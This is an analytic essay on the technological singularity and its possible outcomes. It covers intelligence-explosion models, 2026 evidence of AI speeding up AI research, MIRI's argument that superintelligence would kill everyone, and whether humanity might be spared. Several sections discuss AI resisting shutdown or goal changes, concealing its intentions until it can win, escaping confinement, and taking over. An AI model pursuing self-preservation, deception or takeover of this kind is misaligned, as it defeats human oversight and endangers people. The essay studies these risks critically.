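# What follows a technological singularity: human extinction, controlled superintelligence and the stagnation objection

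## What a technological singularity is, and how its outcomes are sorted

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast, or in too strange a direction, for people to predict. In the usual account, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and people lose control of technology. Writers disagree about whether this will happen, and even more about what would follow. Some expect the machines to kill everyone. Some expect people to survive in a world that machines run, and others think people could keep control of the machines. A few would be content for artificial minds to replace human beings. One objection to human control, the outcome that sounds best, is that the resulting world might be static, repetitive or meaningless.

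The term "singularity" predates the worry about AI. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann about technology speeding up until history reached "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. The British statistician I. J. Good brought intelligent machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people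 ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote the sentence. Good also thought human survival depended on building the machine early, according to one line in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, attached the word "singularity" to Good's idea. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The piece compared the coming change to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, gave a fuller account. It described a point at which people must throw away their models of the world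 because "a new reality rules". Vinge expected this between 2005 and 2030 and saw several ways it could happen, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He considered greater-than-human intelligence essential and thought that without it people would merely get more technical riches than they could absorb.

Good's definition describes a feedback loop, while Vinge's describes a limit on foresight, and either could occur without the other. For example, a feedback loop might run for years while forecasters predict its course quite well. Good and Vinge both have in mind a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, including scientific creativity and strategy.

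### How an intelligence explosion would work

The process begins with AI systems that can do AI research about as well as people. Their owners use them to develop better ones. The improved systems are also better researchers, so the next improvement takes less time, and so on.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) repeats a numerical version of the argument that goes back to Ray Solomonoff and is best known in Eliezer Yudkowsky's wording. In this version, computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once machines of human ability do it, each doubling takes two years of the machines' own working time. The first takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, which means infinitely many doublings within four years.

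Hutter does not take the infinity literally, because physics very probably forbids it. But present computers are so far below the physical limits that a planet's worth of the best possible hardware would approximate infinity well enough.

A less obvious assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Suppose instead that each takes *r* times as much as the one before. The first still takes two years, the next takes 2 × (*r*/2) years, the one after that 2 × (*r*/2)² years, and so on. With *r* = 1, the series adds up to Yudkowsky's four years. With *r* = 1.5, the intervals still shrink, and the total is eight years. With *r* = 2, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. With *r* = 3, progress slows down even though the machines keep getting faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states the same condition without algebra in *The Future of Humanity*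 (2009), where he writes that there can be a singularity only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement for long enough to transform the human condition.

The extra research capacity could come from having more minds, as well as from cleverer ones. Bostrom's example is uploading, which means scanning a human brain in detail and copying the mind into software. If uploading worked and enough computers were available, a skilled workforce could multiply in the minutes or hours it takes to copy a large program.

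### Speed and intelligence

Speed doubles in Yudkowsky's sequence, and much of Hutter's paper is about why speed isn't the same as intelligence. A speed explosion is a rapid increase in computing resources, while an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond human level, where intelligence means something like the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Hutter imagines a society of software minds (insiders) running on ever faster computers while biological humans (outsiders) watch, and asks which of them would notice an explosion.

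If the extra computing power speeds up the whole simulated world evenly, including both the minds and their surroundings, those inside notice no change unless they can see the physical world, which appears to slow down. Their conversations and careers keep the same pace relative to everything around them. If the extra power is used to add more minds instead, no individual becomes faster or cleverer, although the society may produce more inventions per year.

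The outsiders see events speed up until they can't follow them. For a while they can record events and play them back slowly, but they fall further and further behind, and eventually their recording equipment is too slow as well. An efficient society also compresses its information, and perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise. Hutter doubts that people watching this would still connect it with intelligence. So there could be a speed explosion, and perhaps an intelligence explosion, that neither group could recognise.

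This depends a good deal on the speed-up being even. If a mind gets faster while its surroundings don't, it has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions at least up to a point. Hutter leaves open whether intelligence has an upper bound. An AI system in a laboratory seems closer to this uneven case, because it has to wait for experiments. Vinge's distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity also applies here. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind running very fast, and a strongly superhuman one is better in kind. Vinge illustrates the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight.

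Hutter's outsiders may also be in danger, depending on whether the explosion is inward or outward. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes more and more efficient computers, and people can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the computers take over more and more matter. People then compete for resources with minds that outthink them, and can probably only flee until the expansion reaches them.

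### Whether it will happen

The main doubt about a singularity is that research gets harder as it goes on. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have taken the easy ones, that progress stalls at whichever step is slowest, and that physical limits constrain it too. He also points out that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in what computers can do.

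Economists have measured the first of these effects. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Spread over the twenty or so doublings in between, that is roughly 15% more effort each time, or *r* ≈ 1.15, which is far too little to prevent an explosion in the simple model above. The number shouldn't carry much weight, because chips are a favourable case and a model with only one input makes an explosion look more likely. But it suggests that bottlenecks are the more serious half of Thorstad's objection. If AI made nine tenths of the research process instantaneous but didn't speed up the last tenth, such as running experiments or building data centres, research would go ten times faster and then stop accelerating.

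But growth has jumped before. Hutter cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson thinks another such jump could cut the doubling time to a month or even a week. However, the pattern consists of only two transitions, and neither had much to do with machines improving themselves.

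More direct evidence has been available since November 2026. A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic, using internal benchmark scores, computing and staffing data, and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The main conclusion, which was not redacted, is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

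The uncertainty around that figure is large. On Anthropic's own capabilities index the estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out, and including other companies' models brings it down to 1.4. METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. They guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it now, and a smaller part in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is just the point on which one would most like to check the reasoning. Unfortunately, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D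 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a far larger change in the research itself. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to make up the whole difference. It must improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Efficiency gains in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the labour speed-up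 has to be the square of the efficiency speed-up, so Cotra's cautious range of 2 to 3 for efficiency becomes 4 to 9 for labour. Cotra raises the guess to about 10 to allow for Thorstad's point that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

The equal weighting is a convenient assumption and self-reports of productivity are poor evidence, so the agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks. The structure of the calculation still seems right, and either side could cite it. It shows that much automation is already under way. It also shows that a tenfold gain in labour only doubles the pace of progress, and that the labour gain must keep growing to maintain the new pace.

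Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. Cotra describes it as met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" that standard. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, based on METR's report and the wording of the policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

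Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If the speed-up compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data on automation and gets a somewhat slower path, in which the company's AI leads its research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz takes such dates seriously but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear. The evidence from Anthropic makes it hard to maintain that AI cannot speed up AI research, but a year of data from one company, most of it hidden, is not enough to establish whether the speed-up will compound.

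### Alignment and control

Good's word "docile" conflates two properties, alignment and control. Alignment is the match between an AI system's goals and the goals that its makers, or people in general, want it to have. Control is people's ability to direct, limit or correct the system's actions or goals. A controlled superintelligence is one over which people have this ability.

Alignment and control often go together, since a system whose goals match its owners' will usually do as they ask. But prison guards control people whose aims they don't share, and a good surgeon is aligned with an unconscious patient who controls nothing. Similarly, a company might have control without alignment if it got useful work out of a machine with alien goals by keeping it on an isolated computer. A machine that took over the government because it really would govern better, for everyone's benefit, might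 be aligned without being controlled, at least if people cared more about being well governed than about governing themselves.

Vinge had little faith in either kind of safeguard. Eric Drexler, best known for work on nanotechnology, had suggested surrounding a superhuman machine with rules or physical confinement so that people could examine its results and use them safely. Vinge replied that a mind a million times faster than its keepers, with more than 2,700 years to think for each of their days, would find "helpful advice" that also set it free. Building rules into the machine's mind is closer to alignment, but Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines.

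Whose wishes the machine serves also matters. A machine that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes is aligned with the dictator and under human control, but most people would be no better off for it.

### Ways of sorting the outcomes

Bostrom's 2009 essay sorts possible human futures, with or without AI, into four families. In extinction, the species dies out with nothing to continue it. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. A plateau is a lasting halt at or somewhat above the present level of technology. In posthumanity, life is radically different from today, for instance in population, lifespan or control over experience. A singularity would be a fast route to posthumanity, which slow growth could also reach later.

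Bostrom finds the plateau unlikely. People would have to find the will to stop developing technology, enforce that decision in every country and underground laboratory, and maintain it for tens of thousands of years, without using means so drastic that they transformed the human condition anyway. The plateau would be most likely to last under a very stable political system that had great powers of surveillance and chose to keep things as they were. An obedient superintelligence would help such a system considerably.

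These families say little about which futures are good. For that, Bostrom has a second scheme, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which sorts the ways in which humanity could permanently lose its prospects. It relies on the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. The four kinds of existential catastrophe are:

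- human extinction before technological maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity;
- flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably defective;
- subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Life 3.0* (2017), lists twelve scenarios for the aftermath. In three of them a superintelligence holds power over living people: as a "benevolent dictator" that openly runs society, a "protector god" that helps while letting people feel in charge, or a "zookeeper" that keeps a few people alive. The "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that people confine and use. A "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence, and technological progress stalls as a result. Machines replace people violently as "conquerors"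 or gently as "descendants". In a "libertarian utopia" people and machines live side by side under property rights. The remaining four scenarios have no superintelligence: an "egalitarian utopia" without private property, a "1984" world whose human rulers ban research toward superintelligence, a "reversion" to simpler technology, and "self-destruction" before anyone builds a superintelligence.

For the futures that do contain a superintelligence, two questions separate most of the cases: do people survive, and who is in control?

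| | People control the superintelligence | Nobody controls the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **People survive** | Tegmark's enslaved god | Benevolent dictator, protector god, zookeeper |
| **People die out** | A war between groups whose machines obey them | Conquerors, descendants |

The top left box, where people are alive and the machine does what they tell it, is the success by these two questions, but it can include outcomes that Bostrom's 2013 scheme lists alongside extinction. If the people giving the orders like the world as it is, and the machine obeys their order to stop all further development permanently, nobody dies and human control is complete, but the outcome is permanent stagnation. If they first let technology reach its limits and then commit everything to some worthless purpose, the outcome is a flawed realisation. The bottom right box has the opposite problem. Bostrom's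 2009 essay defines an existential disaster as the destruction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential, and Tegmark's descendants are intelligent and come from Earth. If their future were valuable enough, the end of the human species might not count as a disaster under that definition.

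## The case that superintelligence would kill everyone

The best-known argument for extinction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. MIRI presents it in the essay *The Problem*, and its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, make the same case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. They think a safe one may be possible some day, though it could take several generations of researchers to work out how to build it.

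Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally, and they consider the outcome almost certain. A page on the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but that possibility is no reason to soften the warning.

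The argument is about machines pursuing goals of their own. People might also use AI to make weapons, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives as the other broad path to catastrophe, but MIRI's argument doesn't need anyone to misuse anything. It has five premises:

1. Training does not give an AI system the goals its designers intend.
2. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so greater intelligence will not bring a machine round to human values.
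3. Almost any final goal gives an agent reason to survive, gain resources and keep its goal.
4. A superintelligence would be so much more capable than humanity that it would win any conflict.
5. There is no second attempt, because the first serious failure kills the people who would have learned from it.

If all five are true, the first superintelligence takes over the world to do something nobody asked for. But it could take over and leave people alive, so the argument also has to show that the takeover would kill everyone.

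### What training produces

To build a modern AI model, engineers design a learning algorithm that adjusts a very large neural network until its outputs score well. They don't write the model's goals into it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which MIRI calls the most important alignment technique in use, an output scores well if human evaluators would rate it highly. Two networks that please the evaluators equally get the same score, even if one shares their aims and the other pleases them because that serves a quite different aim.

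MIRI compares AI training to evolution. Natural selection favoured leaving descendants, and it produced creatures that like sugar and fat, which used to be reliable signs of good food. After people invented junk food, those tastes no longer reliably led them to good food. MIRI similarly expects a superintelligence to end up with goals that correlated with reward during training but no longer do so afterwards. It thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI a goal of their choosing, so its concern is not that a superintelligence would follow their wishes too literally.

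In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attack a common argument for this premise. The argument is that far more goals fit good behaviour in training than the one the designers wanted, so training will probably produce one of the others. They answer that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't work. The great majority of networks that fit a set of training examples do badly on new ones, yet the networks that training finds usually do well. Predicting which goal training will produce therefore requires knowing which goals it favours, not just how many are possible. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a goal separate from its patterns of behaviour.

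I think the criticism of counting arguments is right, and it weakens MIRI's case, because its essay compares possible goals to lottery tickets, most of which are losers.

But a network that does well on new examples has usually been trained on examples of the same kind. No training run includes a real opportunity to take over the world, so success on ordinary test questions is little evidence of what a system would do if it had one. The objection also doesn't refute the evolution analogy, which describes an actual case of selection producing the wrong goals and doesn't rely on counting.

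MIRI argues that AI systems will have goals, but it uses the word in a weak sense. Stockfish, a chess program, has no feelings about winning, but whatever its opponent does, it finds another way to win. MIRI argues that anything able to carry out long, difficult projects must have goals in this sense, because plans keep going wrong and the system has to keep steering back towards the result. Chatbots that seemed to lack goals were also bad at long projects, and MIRI thinks the two facts are connected. If so, companies that train models for long projects are training them to have goals, whether or not they intend to.

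### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently. It answers a common objection, that a superintelligence would be too clever to devote itself to something pointless. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues for the thesis with a thought experiment about tiny titanium cubes. In it, a person who has to sell cubes to feed a family can work out how to make them very efficiently, even while finding them boring. A mind in which the same calculations drove the actions directly, with no family and no boredom, would make cubes for their own sake. It might also get full marks in an ethics exam, but its answers would have no influence on what it did.

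The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), they argue that orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to given ends. But the claim that machines will surpass people and escape their control is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about whether one's ends are worth having. They conclude that the argument is invalid if the two premises use different senses of the word, and that at least one premise is false if both use the same sense.

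A defender can reply that the cube-maker can think about its goals. It would judge a proposed new goal by how many cubes would result, and reject it. Winning a conflict takes science, strategy and persuasion, none of which obviously requires being willing to revise one's goals. The reply assumes that a mind can see what is right without being moved by it. Some philosophers deny this, but the assumption is reasonable given how many people understand ethics well and still behave badly.

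A more modest complaint is that orthogonality supports a weaker conclusion than its users suggest. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses them of defending the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely. The book's website concedes that orthogonality doesn't establish how easy it is to create an AI with one goal or another. Any claim about that has to rest on the premise about training.

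The third premise, instrumental convergence, explains why an odd goal is dangerous. MIRI's example is an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. The ball would stay where it is if people switched the AI off, and probably also if they gave it a new goal. So the AI has reason to prevent both, even without an instinct for self-preservation or a dislike of people. More power and resources would help it deal with any other obstacle.

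J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, tests this in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), using decision theory to ask what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a corridor with nine further doors, each with its own outcome. An agent that ranks the ten outcomes at random will find its favourite down the corridor nine times out of ten. Gallow finds a general bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, along with biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping one's present desires. But Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or gaining resources, the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The doors example doesn't extend to survival because the world can carry on in any number of ways after an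 agent is switched off, and a random desire might favour any of them.

MIRI's argument doesn't require AI desires to be random, though. Companies train AI systems to do difficult things in the world, and for most difficult things it helps to have money and computers and to remain switched on. Instrumental convergence therefore still applies to large, open-ended goals. It applies much less to an AI whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday, so the strength of MIRI's argument depends heavily on which sort of goal training produces.

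### Winning, with one attempt

MIRI illustrates how large the capability gap could be with an example it considers a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Every week they do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI argues that they would beat the rest of the world for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one.

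MIRI grants that bottlenecks such as experiments would hold these scientists back, but argues that fast thinkers would plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and would prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments. That makes a large advantage likely, though we can't infer from it how large. But the advantage may not need to be so extreme. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems of merely human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could then win if they coordinated.

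MIRI's argument is weaker on timing. *The Problem* asserts that AI becomes vastly better than people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A critic on the forum LessWrong points out that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics and programming, and one of the essay's defenders there admits that the passage is hyperbolic. The critic thinks a takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years with AI systems of roughly human ability before far more capable ones arrived, because they could use those systems in safety research and learn from their failures. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book likewise lists what happens before the first superhuman system among the questions they leave open.

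Defenders of the essay say that even if superintelligence develops slowly, people still have to succeed on the first try. Adler's review of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to landing on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions in advance. The Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something they failed to anticipate. The LessWrong discussion uses the example of a dragon growing up in a city. What people learn from the harmless baby has to work on an adult that can burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or a decade.

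The same defender gives a numerical example. Suppose 24 things change between the systems that can't kill everyone and the ones that can. Researchers see early signs of 12 and imagine six more, which leaves six surprises. If each surprise has even a one in ten chance of being fatal, there is a 47% chance that at least one will be.

The critic replies that every engineer relies on tests in conditions that differ from the real ones, and that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The differences are relevant if the AI is concealing its intentions, because it will then behave well only until it is strong enough to win. If it isn't, evidence from weaker systems should apply to stronger ones much as test results do elsewhere in engineering. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom another commenter quotes, makes a similar distinction. He accepts that there is a first critical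 try but thinks something can be learned before it. His position seems better. It still recognizes the danger, but the size of that danger again depends on what training produces.

### From takeover to death

MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligence that had taken over, or was about to, would kill people. They could threaten it, if only by building a second superintelligence with different goals. They also need air, water, food and sunlight, and it could use that matter and energy for something else. Finally, the by-products of whatever it builds might make the Earth uninhabitable. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such machines don't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect".

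A common objection is that killing everyone is very hard. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk made this point repeatedly, according to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*. Some people live in places that no war or epidemic is likely to reach, and an AI would have little reason to hunt down small groups who posed no threat. This is a good objection to the first route, since an AI can remove a threat without killing everyone. It doesn't work against industrial side effects, which would reach even remote islands.

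An AI might also choose to limit the damage. One reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%.

### A worked example: waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and a planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space. The hotter the surface, the more it radiates, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature measured from absolute zero. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to estimate how long a planet stays habitable if its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing. With the Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C) and about 120,000 terawatts of absorbed sunlight, their formula becomes

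T = 288 × (1 + P/120,000)^¼

where P is the power, in terawatts, that comes from sources other than sunlight. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. If machine industry started from that level and doubled its energy use every year, the results would be:

| Years | Power (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 640 | 0.5% | 0.4 °C |
| 9 | 10,000 | 9% | 6 °C |
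| 10 | 20,000 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 82,000 | 68% | 40 °C |
| 12.6 | 120,000 | 100% | 54 °C |

For the first five years, the machines add less warming than has already happened. Four years later the added warming reaches 6 °C, which Balbi and Lingam say may be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At 12 °C, large parts of the Earth become uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet may start to lose its water. After nearly 13 years, the machines' output matches the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the average surface temperature is about 69 °C.

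The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The machines stay on the Earth's surface. Heat from industry in space would mostly miss the planet.
- Their energy comes from fusion, fission or fuel. Solar panels only add heat by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected, which limits the warming to about 27 °C. But panels on that scale would cover the farmland.
- The atmosphere and the Earth's reflectivity don't change. Balbi and Lingam expect real warming to be worse for a given amount of heat.
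- The surface reaches its new temperature at once. If the top hundred metres of the ocean have to warm up too, everything happens roughly a year and a half later.

The yearly doubling is the assumption that matters most. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. At 15% growth a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity use, that would take 67 years, according to the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026). MIRI thinks self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. Even if the oceans didn't delay the warming, industry would have to double about every nine days from today's level to warm the Earth by 12 °C in three months. Microbes multiply much faster than that, but power stations don't, and the argument that it could take only months depends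 on machines that nobody has built. In the book's fictional scenario, as The Spectator retells it, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil.

The slower version still answers the objection about remote islands. A decade of fast growth would kill even people who were neither a threat nor in the way, if the machines made no effort to avoid killing them.

### Stated probabilities

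MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon respond aggressively. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) writes "I'm not claiming precision" and says the figure reflects fundamental disagreements that will probably stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

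In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the current risk low and was talking about future systems without proper safeguards. He also said that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

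In October Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Turner proved an early theorem on instrumental convergence and later warned against applying it to trained networks.

These people are not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger and Turner set a limit of ten years, Irving sets none, and MIRI assumes that governments fail to act. One person's numbers can also vary. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, as saying that 10% within twenty years is reasonable, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat above 50%. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said between 10% and 90%.

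Small differences in confidence about the premises can produce large differences in the overall probability of extinction. Suppose someone gives the same probability to each of the five premises and to the step from takeover to death, assuming the earlier ones are true. They would need to be about 98% sure of each to reach 90% overall, 89% to reach 50%, and 68% to reach 10%. So a person who finds every step more likely than not can still end up at 10%. This calculation somewhat understates MIRI's case, because extinction could happen even if one of the premises were false, for instance through AI systems of only human ability.

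Surveys give lower numbers. In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Its smaller 2022 survey produced the same medians, and in 2016 researchers gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. These surveys all predate the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

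These figures are estimates rather than measured frequencies, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. They do show that many people who build the technology are concerned, though few share the near-certainty at MIRI. They are a poor guide to whether the argument is sound, partly because many respondents may not know it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

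## The case that people would survive without being in control

People could lose control of AI and still survive. Machines that seized power might have some small reason to keep people alive. People could also lose control gradually, without any seizure, as companies and governments gave more jobs to AI until people had little influence over those institutions. Some people would willingly obey a machine that governed better than humans do.

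### Would a superintelligence spare the Earth?

The hope that a misaligned superintelligence would leave people alone often starts from the size of the solar system. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches the Earth's orbit it covers a sphere with a radius *d* of 150 million kilometres. The Earth, whose radius *R* is 6,400 kilometres, blocks a disc-shaped patch of that sphere. Its share of the light is

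πR² / 4πd² = 6,400² / (4 × 150,000,000²) ≈ 1 / 2,200,000,000

A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth and lose only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy.

Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, yet Arnault won't send you $77. He could spend it on a particular cookie, but he would do so because he wanted the cookie, and his wealth would explain almost nothing about the purchase. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because his whole fortune would fund only 2.2 billion gifts of $77, far fewer than the number of possible gifts. A superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts,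 so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Perhaps people could pay for their sunlight through trade. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each has the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

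But this only compares trading with leaving each other alone. Freedonia might do better still by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and many were slaughtered. To keep their sunlight by trade, people would have to use it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than anything it could make with the same light.

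Paul Christiano argues that even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would lead an AI to spare them, because it would gain so little by killing them. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, mainly from avoiding a delay of perhaps a month in its industrial growth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, help aliens or treat fictional characters well. He also thinks minds acquire preferences in messy ways, so an AI could easily end up caring a little about the civilisation that built it.

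Soares, who wrote the essay, finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expects such an AI to satisfy that preference with an improved replacement, much as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. A "tiny" preference may also be too weak to save people, because a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy. A mind that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last would spare people only if it valued them more than anything else it could do with a galaxy, which is a fairly strong preference by ordinary standards.

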